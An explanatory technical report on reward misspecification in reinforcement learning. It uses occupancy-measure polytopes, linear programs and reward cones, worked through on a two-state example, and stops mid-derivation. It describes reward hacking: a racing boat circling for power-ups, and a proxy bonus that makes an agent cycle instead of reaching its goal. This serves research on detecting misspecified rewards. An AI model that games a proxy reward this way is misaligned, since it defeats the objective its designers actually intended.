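# Comparing reward functions through the geometry of achievable policies

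## Policies, rewards and how often a policy visits each state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in a high total of numerical rewards. Somebody has to supply the reward function, the rule that assigns those numbers, and for most tasks nobody can write one that captures exactly what they want. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed against following distance, lane position, the nearness of pedestrians and other factors. Both researchers could drive, but they did not believe they could state the right weights for these factors. Engineers therefore write an approximate reward function, or fit one to human demonstrations and judgements, and train the program on that. It matters a good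 deal how far this reward function is from the one that expresses what people want.

A policy can be represented as a point in space whose coordinates are how often it visits each state and takes each action there. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and the best policy for that reward is the point furthest along that direction. Comparing two reward functions then means comparing their directions over the set of points that policies can achieve.

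### The Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, an agent (the "learner and decision maker" in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*) takes an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a next state. An MDP consists of the states and actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the probability of starting in each state, a reward $R(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In the usual definition, which appears in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026), the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. In what follows, there are finitely many states and actions, and $\gamma < 1$.

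A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. It is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in every state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

A reward that arrives at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so early rewards weigh more than late ones. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* also contains an interpretation of discounting as a risk of death. If the agent has an independent chance of $1-\gamma$ of dying after every step, and receives no rewards after death, its expected total of undiscounted rewards equals the return above.

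An optimal policy for a reward is one with the highest return. Several policies can be optimal, but at least one of them is always deterministic.

The true reward, $R_0$, expresses what people want. A proxy reward is an imperfect one that the agent optimises in its place. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that was meant to finish the race but was rewarded for its score. It spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) argues that in practice one should usually think of a reward function as a proxy for the objective, not as its definition. The true and proxy rewards belong to the same environment, so the comparison varies only $R$ and keeps the states, actions, transitions, start and discount fixed.

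Some rewards also depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues average such a reward over the possible next states, which turns $R(s,a,s')$ into $R(s,a)$ without changing any policy's return.

### Counting visits first

The return is hard to work with as a function of the policy, because raising the probability of one action in one state changes how often the policy visits later states, and these effects compound. It is easier to count the visits first and then apply the rewards.

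The occupancy measure of a policy is the vector of its discounted visit frequencies, with one entry for each state-action pair:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Now take the return. The expected reward at step $t$ is the reward of each pair times the probability of that pair at step $t$, added up over all pairs. Put that into the definition of the return and swap the order of the two sums:

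$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, R(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)\right] R(s,a) = \eta^\pi \cdot R.$$

The swap is valid because the discounted probabilities have a finite sum and the rewards are bounded. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves the identity this way while studying how one party can set rewards to steer another. Nearly everything else depends on this identity. The dynamics and the policy affect the return only through $\eta^\pi$, and preferences affect it only through $R$. Because the return is a dot product, it is linear in the occupancy measure in any environment.

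Wu and colleagues also show that the entries of any occupancy measure sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, because exactly one state-action pair occurs at each step and the weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to that total. For the mortal agent, the entry for a pair is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state before it dies, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is its average lifespan in steps.

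Conventions vary between papers. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, multiply every entry by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries sum to 1 and form a probability distribution. Each entry is then the probability of finding the agent at that pair at a random time drawn from a geometric distribution. Skalse and colleagues leave the factor out and call the entries discounted visit counts. The numbers below also leave it out, which keeps the return equal to a plain dot product.

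### An environment with two states

An example environment has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and go. Stay always keeps the agent in its current state, and go always moves it to the other one. The agent starts in A, and $\gamma = 0.5$. Vectors list the state-action pairs in the order (A-stay, A-go, B-stay, B-go).

A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so there are four such policies. Two of them stay in A. These two differ only in what they would do in B, which they never reach, so they have the same occupancy measure. The four policies therefore give three distinct vectors.

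If the agent always stays, it takes A-stay at every step, with total weight $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$. If it goes to B and stays there, it takes A-go once, at step 0, with weight 1, and B-stay from step 1 onwards, with total weight $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 1$. If it cycles forever, it takes A-go at the even steps, with total weight $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac43$, and B-go at the odd steps, with total weight $\tfrac12 + \tfrac18 + \dots = \tfrac23$. Each vector sums to 2, as it should.

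Suppose people want the agent to settle in B. The true reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise, so $R_0 = (0,0,1,0)$. A designer who worries that the agent will never leave A might add a bonus $b > 0$ for leaving A, which gives the proxy $R_b = (0,b,1,0)$. The returns are now simple dot products.

| Policy | Occupancy measure | Return under $R_0$ | Return under $R_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | $\eta_1 = (2, 0, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
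| Go to B and stay | $\eta_2 = (0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 1 | $1+b$ |
| Cycle for ever | $\eta_3 = (0, \tfrac43, 0, \tfrac23)$ | 0 | $\tfrac43 b$ |

When the bonus is small, the best policy under $R_b$ is still to go to B and stay, which earns $1+b$. Cycling earns $\tfrac43 b$ because it collects the bonus repeatedly, as the boat did with its power-ups. The two policies tie at 4 when $b=3$, and cycling earns more for any larger $b$. At $b=4$ it earns $\tfrac{16}{3}$ against 5, although its true return is zero.

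The threshold for $b$ falls as the discount factor $\gamma$ rises. Under the proxy, settling in B earns $b + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and cycling earns $b/(1-\gamma^2)$, so cycling earns more when $b$ exceeds $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$. A bonus of 2.5 is therefore harmless at $\gamma = 0.5$, where the threshold is 3, but makes cycling optimal under the proxy at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the threshold is about 2.1.

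One way to check a proxy reward is to train an agent on it and watch how the agent behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Training is often expensive, and if the agent behaves badly, the behaviour alone does not show whether the reward is wrong or training failed to optimise a good reward. Good behaviour does not show that the reward is right either. Suppose a learned reward gets a user's favourite outcome right but swaps the second best with the worst. The agent goes to the favourite until some change in the environment puts it out of reach, and then heads for the worst. The bonus of 2.5 would pass the same sort of inspection at $\gamma = 0.5$. Scoring the reward on held-out data does not solve the problem, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, because optimisation carries the agent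 away from the data on which the reward was checked. Comparing the proxy directly with the true reward avoids the training run, but Gleave and colleagues grant that people rarely have a true reward outside benchmarks.

### What the vector keeps and what it drops

Randomised policies show why the change of variables is useful. Suppose the agent leaves A with probability $p$ at each step and stays in B once there. It is still in A at step $t$ with probability $(1-p)^t$, so its discounted time in A is $2/(1+p)$, and the remaining $2p/(1+p)$ of its total of 2 goes to staying in B. The true return is therefore $2p/(1+p)$, which is not linear in $p$. At $p = \tfrac12$ it is $\tfrac23$, whereas a straight line from 0 to 1 would give $\tfrac12$. The true return is linear in the occupancy measure, because it equals the third entry. At $p = \tfrac12$ the occupancy measure is $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac23,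 0)$, which again gives a return of $\tfrac23$.

The policies considered so far choose actions using only the current state. When $\gamma<1$, letting a policy also use its history adds no new occupancy measures. For example, the plan "stay in A for one step, then go to B and stay there" has occupancy measure $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. Of the $\tfrac32$ units of discounted time that the agent spends in A, it spends $\tfrac12$ unit, or a third, on going to B. A memoryless policy that leaves A with probability $\tfrac13$ at every step and stays in B has the same occupancy measure. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove the general result. For any policy that uses its history, dividing the discounted visits to each state-action pair by the discounted visits to its state gives the action probabilities of a memoryless policy with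 the same occupancy measure, and so the same return under every reward.

The planner, however, always reaches B at step 2, while the memoryless agent may reach it at step 1 or stay in A for a long time. Laroche and colleagues stress that equal occupancy measures do not imply equal distributions over whole runs. These vectors therefore don't show how likely an agent is to reach B by a deadline, unless the state includes a clock.

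Feature expectations compress the description further. A realistic environment has far too many state-action pairs to list, so people describe situations by a handful of features. For the driving task, Abbeel and Ng suggest features such as whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. Write $\phi(s,a)$ for the vector of feature values at a pair. (They use features of states alone, and remark in a footnote that actions add no difficulty.) The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of those features:

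$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, \phi(s,a) = F\eta^\pi,$$

where the matrix $F$ has the feature vector of each pair as a column. The construction is the same as before, with features in place of pairs. If every pair has a feature of its own, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere, $F$ is the identity matrix and the feature expectations are the occupancy measure. In later work the same totals also go by the name of successor features, as in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019), where the count starts from a given state and action.

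When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R = w \cdot \phi$, the return is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$ by the same exchange of sums. Abbeel and Ng based an imitation method on this. If a policy's feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of an expert's and the unknown weight vector has length at most 1, the two returns differ by at most $\|w\| \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\| \le \epsilon$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The learner can therefore match the expert's return to within $\epsilon$ without knowing the expert's reward, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the method for this reason.

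The guarantee needs features rich enough to express the true reward, and it is easy to choose features that are not. Several policies can share the same feature expectations, an ambiguity that the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) treats as a reason to impose further conditions on the solution. In the two-state environment, let the only features be "in A" and "in B". The policy that cycles forever and the policy that leaves A with probability $\tfrac12$ and stays in B then both have feature expectations $(\tfrac43, \tfrac23)$, but their true returns are 0 and $\tfrac23$. Any weights on these two features give both policies the same return, because $R_0$ depends on what the agent does in B and the features record only that it is there. Abbeel and Ng show that the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest error in the reward at any state, so it is limited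 when the features nearly fit. Here the error is large. The closest fit to $R_0$ gives $\tfrac12$ for every step in B, which is too little for staying and too much for leaving, and it assigns both policies a return of $\tfrac13$.

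## Constructing the set of achievable visit frequencies

Every occupancy measure in the two-state environment is a list of four non-negative numbers that sum to 2, but most such lists do not correspond to any policy. For example, $(0,0,2,0)$ would require the agent to stay in B from the first step, but the agent starts in A. The achievable lists are those that also satisfy one linear equation per state.

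### The flow constraints

An agent is in a state either because it started there or because its last action led there. Write $p_0(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, and let $x$ be any vector with one entry for each state-action pair. The flow constraints are

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s, \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every pair}.$$

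The left side is the total discounted visits to $s$. On the right, each unit of visits to a pair $(s',a')$ leads to $P(s \mid s',a')$ units of visits to $s$ one step later, discounted by a further factor of $\gamma$.

The occupancy measure of any policy satisfies these equations. The probability of being in $s$ at step $t+1$ is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the probability of the pair at step $t$ times the probability that it leads to $s$. Multiplying this by $\gamma^{t+1}$, summing over $t$ and adding the starting term gives the equation for $s$. If $m$ is the sum of all the entries, adding the equations for all states gives $m = 1 + \gamma m$, so $m = 1/(1-\gamma)$ without a separate constraint.

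In the example, with $\gamma = 0.5$, the two equations are

$$x_{\text{A-stay}} + x_{\text{A-go}} = 1 + \tfrac12\left(x_{\text{A-stay}} + x_{\text{B-go}}\right), \qquad x_{\text{B-stay}} + x_{\text{B-go}} = \tfrac12\left(x_{\text{A-go}} + x_{\text{B-stay}}\right).$$

The list $(0,0,2,0)$ fails both. To find every solution, let $u$ be the entry for B-stay and $v$ the entry for B-go. The second equation then gives $u + 2v$ for A-go, and the first gives $2 - 2u - 3v$ for A-stay. The solutions are therefore

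$$(2-2u-3v,\; u+2v,\; u,\; v) \quad \text{with } u \ge 0,\ v \ge 0,\ 2u+3v \le 2.$$

This is a triangle with corners at $(u,v) = (0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac23)$, which are the occupancy measures $\eta_1$ (always stay), $\eta_2$ (go to B and stay) and $\eta_3$ (cycle forever).

### From a solution back to a policy

So far this shows only that policies produce solutions. For the converse, take any solution $x$ and divide each entry by the total for its state:

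$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

Write $\rho(s)$ for the total in the denominator, and $P_\pi(s \mid s')$ for the probability that the policy $\pi$ takes the agent from $s'$ to $s$. The flow constraints then become

$$\rho(s) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s \mid s')\,\rho(s').$$

The state totals of $\pi$'s own occupancy measure solve the same equations, and these have only one solution. If there were two, their difference $d$ would satisfy $d(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s \mid s')\, d(s')$. Since $P_\pi$ only moves weight between states, the sum of $|d(s)|$ would be at most $\gamma$ times itself, so $d$ must be zero. Hence $x$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$, and the solutions of the flow constraints are exactly the achievable occupancy measures. For instance, $u = v = \tfrac14$ gives $(\tfrac34, \tfrac34, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, and dividing each entry by its state's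 total gives every action probability $\tfrac12$, which is the uniformly random policy.

(Karwowski and colleagues print the division with an extra factor of $1-\gamma$. It must be a slip, because the action probabilities in a state would then sum to $1-\gamma$.)

If a state's total is zero, the division is 0/0, and the policy can take any action there because the agent never reaches that state. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) therefore defines the recovery step as a map from an occupancy measure to a set of policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the correspondence a bijection, which is right only if every policy visits every state. Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, explicitly assume this and note that it holds whenever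 $\gamma < 1$ and the agent has some chance of starting in each state. The assumption fails in the example because every policy that never leaves A has the occupancy measure $\eta_1$, whatever it would do in B.

### Corners, dimension and shape

The set of achievable visit frequencies is defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, so it is convex with flat sides. It is also bounded, because the frequencies are non-negative and have a fixed sum, so it is a polytope. A vertex, or corner, is a point of the polytope that does not lie strictly between two others.

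The occupancy measure of every deterministic policy is a vertex of the achievable set. Suppose it were an average of two other achievable points. Both points would have to be zero wherever it is zero, because neither can have negative entries. They would therefore belong to policies that take the same action as the deterministic one in every state they visit, so both would equal the original occupancy measure, which is a contradiction. Wu and colleagues use this argument and also prove the converse, that every vertex is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. For each vertex, there is a reward that only that vertex maximises. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the vertex must be that policy's occupancy measure.

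Karwowski and colleagues prove the converse constructively. Given a policy that randomises, they pick one of the actions it takes in each state it visits, which defines a deterministic policy. They then subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's occupancy measure that leaves no entry negative, which makes at least one more entry zero. The remainder, rescaled to the right total, still satisfies the flow constraints, so the step can be repeated until no randomness is left. For the uniformly random policy, subtracting $\tfrac38\eta_3$ from $(\tfrac34, \tfrac34, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ leaves $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, 0)$. Subtracting $\tfrac14\eta_2$ then leaves $(\tfrac34, 0, 0, 0)$, which is $\tfrac38\eta_1$. The random policy's occupancy measure is therefore a weighted average of the three corners, with weights $\tfrac38$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac38$.

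The $|S||A|$ entries satisfy $|S|$ independent equations, which leaves $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions. Müller and Montúfar show that the polytope has this full dimension if some policy visits every state. Each state that no policy can reach has only zero entries, which reduces the dimension by $|A|-1$. The polytope in the example has $2 \times (2-1) = 2$ dimensions, so the triangle lies in a plane within four-dimensional space.

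The set is a triangle, although there are four deterministic policies. The policies form a square whose coordinates are the probabilities of leaving A and of leaving B. The policies that never leave A make up one side of this square, and they all map to the single point $\eta_1$. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) describes the same effect for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where deterministic policies that differ only in states they cannot reach share one vector. In general, a deterministic policy that leaves $r$ states unvisited shares its point with $|A|^r - 1$ others.

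The polytope regains its fourth corner if the agent starts in B with probability 0.1. Always staying then gives $(1.8, 0, 0.2, 0)$, while staying in A and leaving B gives $(1.9, 0, 0, 0.1)$. The starting distribution therefore has to be correct, because a polytope built for an agent that always starts in A contains no information about what an agent that never leaves A would do if placed in B.

### The linear program

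The return is $R \cdot x$, so finding an optimal policy amounts to maximising a linear function over the polytope:

$$\text{maximise } R \cdot x \quad \text{subject to the flow constraints.}$$

This is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve efficiently. Müller and Montúfar trace it to papers by Manne, De Ghellinck and d'Epenoux from 1960 to 1963. It has $|S||A|$ variables and $|S|$ equations, so it is compact even when the set has far too many corners to list.

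Each equation has a multiplier, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls a shadow price. The multiplier for a state is the best return obtainable from that state. Under the true reward, which gives 1 for each step of staying in B, the multiplier is 2 for B and 1 for A. Moving 0.1 of the starting probability from A to B should therefore raise the best true return by $0.1 \times (2-1)$, from 1 to 1.1. Calculating the return directly gives the same result, since an agent that heads for B and stays there now collects $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$.

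Requirements are also easy to add. Milosevic and Scherf point out that the problem is still a linear program when the requirements are linear in the occupancy measure, such as a limit on time spent in a dangerous state. Suppose the agent must spend at least $\tfrac32$ of its 2 units of discounted time in A. This cuts off part of the triangle, and the highest true return in what remains is $\tfrac12$, at $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. That point is halfway along the edge between $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, so no deterministic memoryless policy attains it. To reach it, the agent has to use its history or randomise, which it can do in more than one way.

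### Two ways of mixing policies

Suppose the agent flips a fair coin before its first step, then either stays in A for the whole run or goes to B and stays there. Its occupancy measure is the average of the occupancy measures for these two behaviors, $\tfrac12\eta_1 + \tfrac12\eta_2 = (1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, and its return under any reward is the average of their returns.

If we instead average the action probabilities, the agent leaves A with probability $\tfrac12$ at every step, which gives $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac23, 0)$. This point is on the same edge, but two thirds of the way to $\eta_2$. An agent that flips a new coin at each step gets another chance to leave every time it stays, so it spends less time in A than one that flips once. To reach the midpoint, it must leave with the lower probability of $\tfrac13$ found in the previous section.

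Müller and Montúfar have a general formula for two policies $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ that differ in only one state $\tilde s$. If the agent uses $\pi_1$'s action probabilities there with weight $\lambda$ and $\pi_0$'s with weight $1-\lambda$, its occupancy measure moves a fraction

$$c(\lambda) = \lambda\,\frac{\rho_\lambda(\tilde s)}{\rho_1(\tilde s)}$$

of the way from $\eta^{\pi_0}$ to $\eta^{\pi_1}$, where $\rho_\lambda(\tilde s)$ and $\rho_1(\tilde s)$ are the discounted visits to $\tilde s$ under the mixture and under $\pi_1$. Between always staying and settling in B, $c(\lambda) = 2\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is $\tfrac23$ at $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ at $\lambda = \tfrac13$. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, solve the reverse problem for long-run averages, starting from the wanted point on an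 edge and finding the action probabilities that reach it. They also prove that neighbouring corners differ in one state's action, so changing a policy in one state at a time is enough to reach any point on an edge.

If the two policies differ in several states, averaging their action probabilities can give visit frequencies that are not on the segment between theirs. For example, "always stay" and "cycle for ever" both have a true return of 0, and so does choosing between them with a coin flip at the start. Averaging their action probabilities instead gives the uniformly random policy, which sometimes stays in B and has a true return of $\tfrac14$.

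The result of averaging action probabilities can even depend on behaviour that the occupancy measure leaves out. The policy that stays in A but would leave B has the same occupancy measure as "always stay", $\eta_1$. Averaging its action probabilities with those of cycling gives a policy that leaves A half the time and always leaves B, with occupancy measure $(\tfrac45, \tfrac45, 0, \tfrac25)$ and a true return of 0. Statements about straight lines in the polytope are therefore about choosing one policy at random at the start and following it throughout. They carry over to averages of action probabilities only with a correction like $c(\lambda)$, and only when the policies differ in a single state.

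### Policies with memory

An agent that flips a coin once has to remember the outcome, so its policy depends on history. Laroche and colleagues proved that such policies add no new occupancy measures when $\gamma < 1$. The argument that every policy satisfies the flow constraints used only the fact that the next state depends on the current state and action, so it also applies to policies with memory. The occupancy measure of a policy with memory therefore satisfies the constraints, and dividing its value for each state and action by the total for that state gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure.

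The coin flip thus gives the same point $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ as two behaviours from the previous section, waiting one step before leaving and leaving with probability $\tfrac13$ at every step. Yet half of the coin-flipper's runs never reach B. Laroche and colleagues note that the match holds for only one discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the memoryless policy that matches the coin flip must leave A with probability $\tfrac1{11}$.

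The result is useful for data from mixed sources. Laroche and colleagues mention medical records, in which different doctors follow different policies when treating patients. One memoryless policy reproduces the visit frequencies of the whole collection, so guarantees that assume the data came from a single memoryless policy also hold for such data. Estimating this policy requires weighting each visit at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, since unweighted counts can give the wrong policy. The theorem excludes policies that carry memory from one episode into the next, because their visit frequencies change as they learn.

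### Projecting onto features

The feature expectations $F\eta^\pi$ are a linear function of the occupancy measure. Linear maps send polytopes to polytopes, so the achievable feature expectations also form a polytope. Each of its corners comes from a corner of the original polytope, which corresponds to a deterministic policy. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) gives the corresponding result for several returns. The converse can fail, as Luo and Pappas note, because a corner of the original polytope may map to the interior of the new one.

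This happens in the example with the single feature "time in B", which is $u + v$. Always staying in A gives 0, settling in B gives 1 and cycling gives $\tfrac23$. The triangle collapses to the interval from 0 to 1, with cycling inside it. A positive weight on the feature makes settling in B optimal, a negative weight makes staying in A optimal, and a weight of zero makes every policy optimal. No non-zero weight makes cycling optimal, but the proxy $R_b$ does once its bonus for leaving A exceeds 3. An analysis using only this feature would therefore miss that failure.

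*Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) contains a more extreme case. A first action leads to one of $m$ states, the $i$-th with probability $2^{i-1}/(2^m-1)$. In each state, the agent chooses a final action worth 0 or 1 on the only feature. Each subset of states in which it chooses 1 gives a different expected total, because the probabilities are proportional to distinct powers of two. With $m = 10$, there are 1,024 distinct totals, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and 1,022 of them lie strictly inside the interval.

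A projection doesn't affect the comparison if the features can express every reward being compared. With the two features "leaves A" and "stays in B", the corners become $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(\tfrac43, 0)$, which still form a triangle, and $R_b$ becomes the weight vector $(b,1)$. This projection loses no information because two numbers are enough to locate a point in a two-dimensional set.

The two rewards can also serve as the features, which gives a two-dimensional picture of an environment of any size. With $b = 4$, the corners in terms of (true return, proxy return) are $(0,0)$, $(1,5)$ and $(0,\tfrac{16}{3})$. Luo and Pappas use this kind of picture for a sensor that has to balance its receiver's estimation error against how often it transmits. Each corner on the trade-off curve is a policy that transmits once the last successful update reaches a threshold age. They can trace the curve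 by comparing neighbouring thresholds, without solving a decision problem for each possible penalty on transmitting.

### Choices to make before building the set

**Discounted or average reward.** For average reward, the entries are long-run fractions of time. The starting term disappears from the flow constraints, and a separate constraint is needed to make the entries sum to 1. In the example, the flow constraints then require only that the agent leaves A as often as it leaves B, and the corners are $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$.

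Recovering a policy can now go wrong. The point $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12, 0)$ satisfies the constraints, and an agent can achieve it by flipping a coin at the start. Division turns it into "stay in both states", but an agent that follows this policy from A never reaches B. No memoryless policy achieves the point exactly, though one that leaves each state with the same tiny probability comes close. Luo and Pappas avoid the problem by assuming that the environment is unichain, meaning that every memoryless policy has just one group of states in which the agent ends up for good. "Always stay" violates this assumption because A and B each form a separate group. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) calls a policy with more than one such group multichain. For environments that allow such policies, *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) presents a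 method that finds a memoryless policy with the required frequencies if one exists. One can check a recovered policy by computing its frequencies and comparing them with the original point.

The criterion also affects which proxies look safe. A bonus that the agent collects only once doesn't change a long-run average, so settling in B earns 1 per step under $R_b$ whatever the bonus is. Cycling earns $b/2$ per step, which is more than 1 when $b > 2$. A bonus of 2.5 therefore looks harmful under the average criterion, although it is harmless at $\gamma = 0.5$. If a proxy is safe at some discount factors but not others, the polytope has to use the discount factor that the agent will train with.

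**States or state-action pairs.** Adding up the entries for each state gives a shorter vector, which is sufficient if rewards depend only on the state. In the example, this maps the three corners to $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(\tfrac43,\tfrac23)$, which lie on one line, with cycling again between the other two. These totals are the features "in A" and "in B" from the previous section, which were too coarse for $R_0$ and are also too coarse for $R_b$.

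**Choosing features.** A set of features is bad if two policies have equal feature expectations but different true returns. In a small environment, one can use the linear program to search for such a pair by maximising the difference in true return between two occupancy measures with equal feature expectations. If the maximum is zero, the features determine the true return. With "time in B" as the only feature, the maximum is $\tfrac23$, and the search finds the pair from the previous section, where one policy cycles and the other leaves A with probability $\tfrac12$ and then stays in B.

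## Finding the optimal policies for a reward and the rewards for a policy

The linear program returns one optimal policy for a given reward, but it doesn't show which other policies are equally good or which other rewards would make that policy optimal. A designer needs to know every policy an optimiser might choose under a proxy reward, and anyone who infers a reward from behaviour needs to know which other rewards would explain it.

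### Optimal policies form a face

The return $R \cdot \eta$ is constant on any flat sheet perpendicular to $R$, and it rises as the sheet moves in the direction of $R$. The optimal occupancy measures are the last points of the polytope that the sheet touches as it moves in that direction. They form a face, which may be a corner, an edge, a larger flat piece or the whole polytope.

Two corners tie only if $R$ is exactly perpendicular to the line between them, so almost every reward has a single optimal corner. Hand-written rewards produce ties more often than randomly drawn ones because they contain many zeros and repeated numbers. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, which has no direction, and under any other constant reward $c$, because every policy earns $c/(1-\gamma)$.

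The multipliers of the linear program reveal the whole face. Let $v(s)$ be the best return obtainable from state $s$, and define

$$\Delta(s,a) = v(s) - R(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

which is the loss from taking action $a$ once in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It is never negative. Multiplying each flow constraint by $v(s)$ and adding them up gives

$$R \cdot \eta = \sum_s p_0(s)\, v(s) - \sum_{s,a} \eta(s,a)\, \Delta(s,a).$$

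A policy is therefore optimal exactly when it never visits a pair with a positive loss. We can find the face by solving the program once, computing the losses and setting the entries with positive losses to zero.

The proxy $R_3 = (0,3,1,0)$ gives a reward of 3 for leaving A, so $v(\text{A}) = 4$ and $v(\text{B}) = 2$. Staying in A gives $0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 2$, a loss of 2. In B, staying gives $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 2$ and leaving gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 2$, so neither action has a loss. The optimal face is the edge where the A-stay entry is zero, between $\eta_2$ (go to B and stay) and $\eta_3$ (cycle for ever). Any policy that always leaves A gets a proxy return of 4, whatever it does in B. The true return runs from 1 down to 0 along this edge, but optimising the proxy does not favour either end.

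### Three cones of rewards

A reward in the two-state environment has four entries, but only two combinations of them affect which policies are optimal:

$$x = R \cdot (\eta_2 - \eta_1), \qquad y = R \cdot (\eta_3 - \eta_1).$$

These are the advantages of settling in B and of cycling over always staying in A. Writing $R = (r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4)$ gives $x = r_2 + r_3 - 2r_1$ and $y = \tfrac43 r_2 + \tfrac23 r_4 - 2r_1$. Comparing the three returns then divides the plane:

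- always staying is optimal when $x \le 0$ and $y \le 0$;
- going to B and staying is optimal when $x \ge 0$ and $x \ge y$;
- cycling is optimal when $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$.

Each region is a cone, meaning it contains every positive multiple of its members. Neighbouring cones share a ray, and for rewards on that ray, every policy on an edge of the triangle is optimal. All three cones meet at the origin, where every policy is optimal.

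The true reward sits at $(1, 0)$, inside the cone for settling in B. The proxy $R_b$ sits at $(1+b, \tfrac43 b)$, so it moves along a straight line as the bonus $b$ changes. As $b$ increases, the proxy reaches the ray $x = y$ at $b = 3$ and then enters the cone for cycling. As $b$ decreases, it reaches the ray $x = 0$ at $b = -1$. If the penalty for leaving A is greater than 1, the agent's best policy is to stay there forever.

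Some nonzero rewards also map to the origin of this plane. For example, $(0, 1, -1, -2)$ has $x = y = 0$, although it looks like an incentive to leave A. Rewards that differ by such a vector give the same comparisons between policies, and the next section removes these differences.

### From a policy back to its rewards

The set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal is its normal cone:

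$$N(\eta^\pi) = \{R : R \cdot (\eta^\pi - \eta) \ge 0 \text{ for every achievable } \eta\}.$$

A linear function on a polytope attains its maximum at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. There can be up to $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, but a shorter test only checks the effect of changing one action in one state.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward from behaviour that one assumes to be optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation in steps. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a vector $r$. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. The policy's returns from each state satisfy $v =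 r + \gamma P_\pi v$, so $v = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r$. The policy is optimal from every state if no single action leads to better next states than its own, which means

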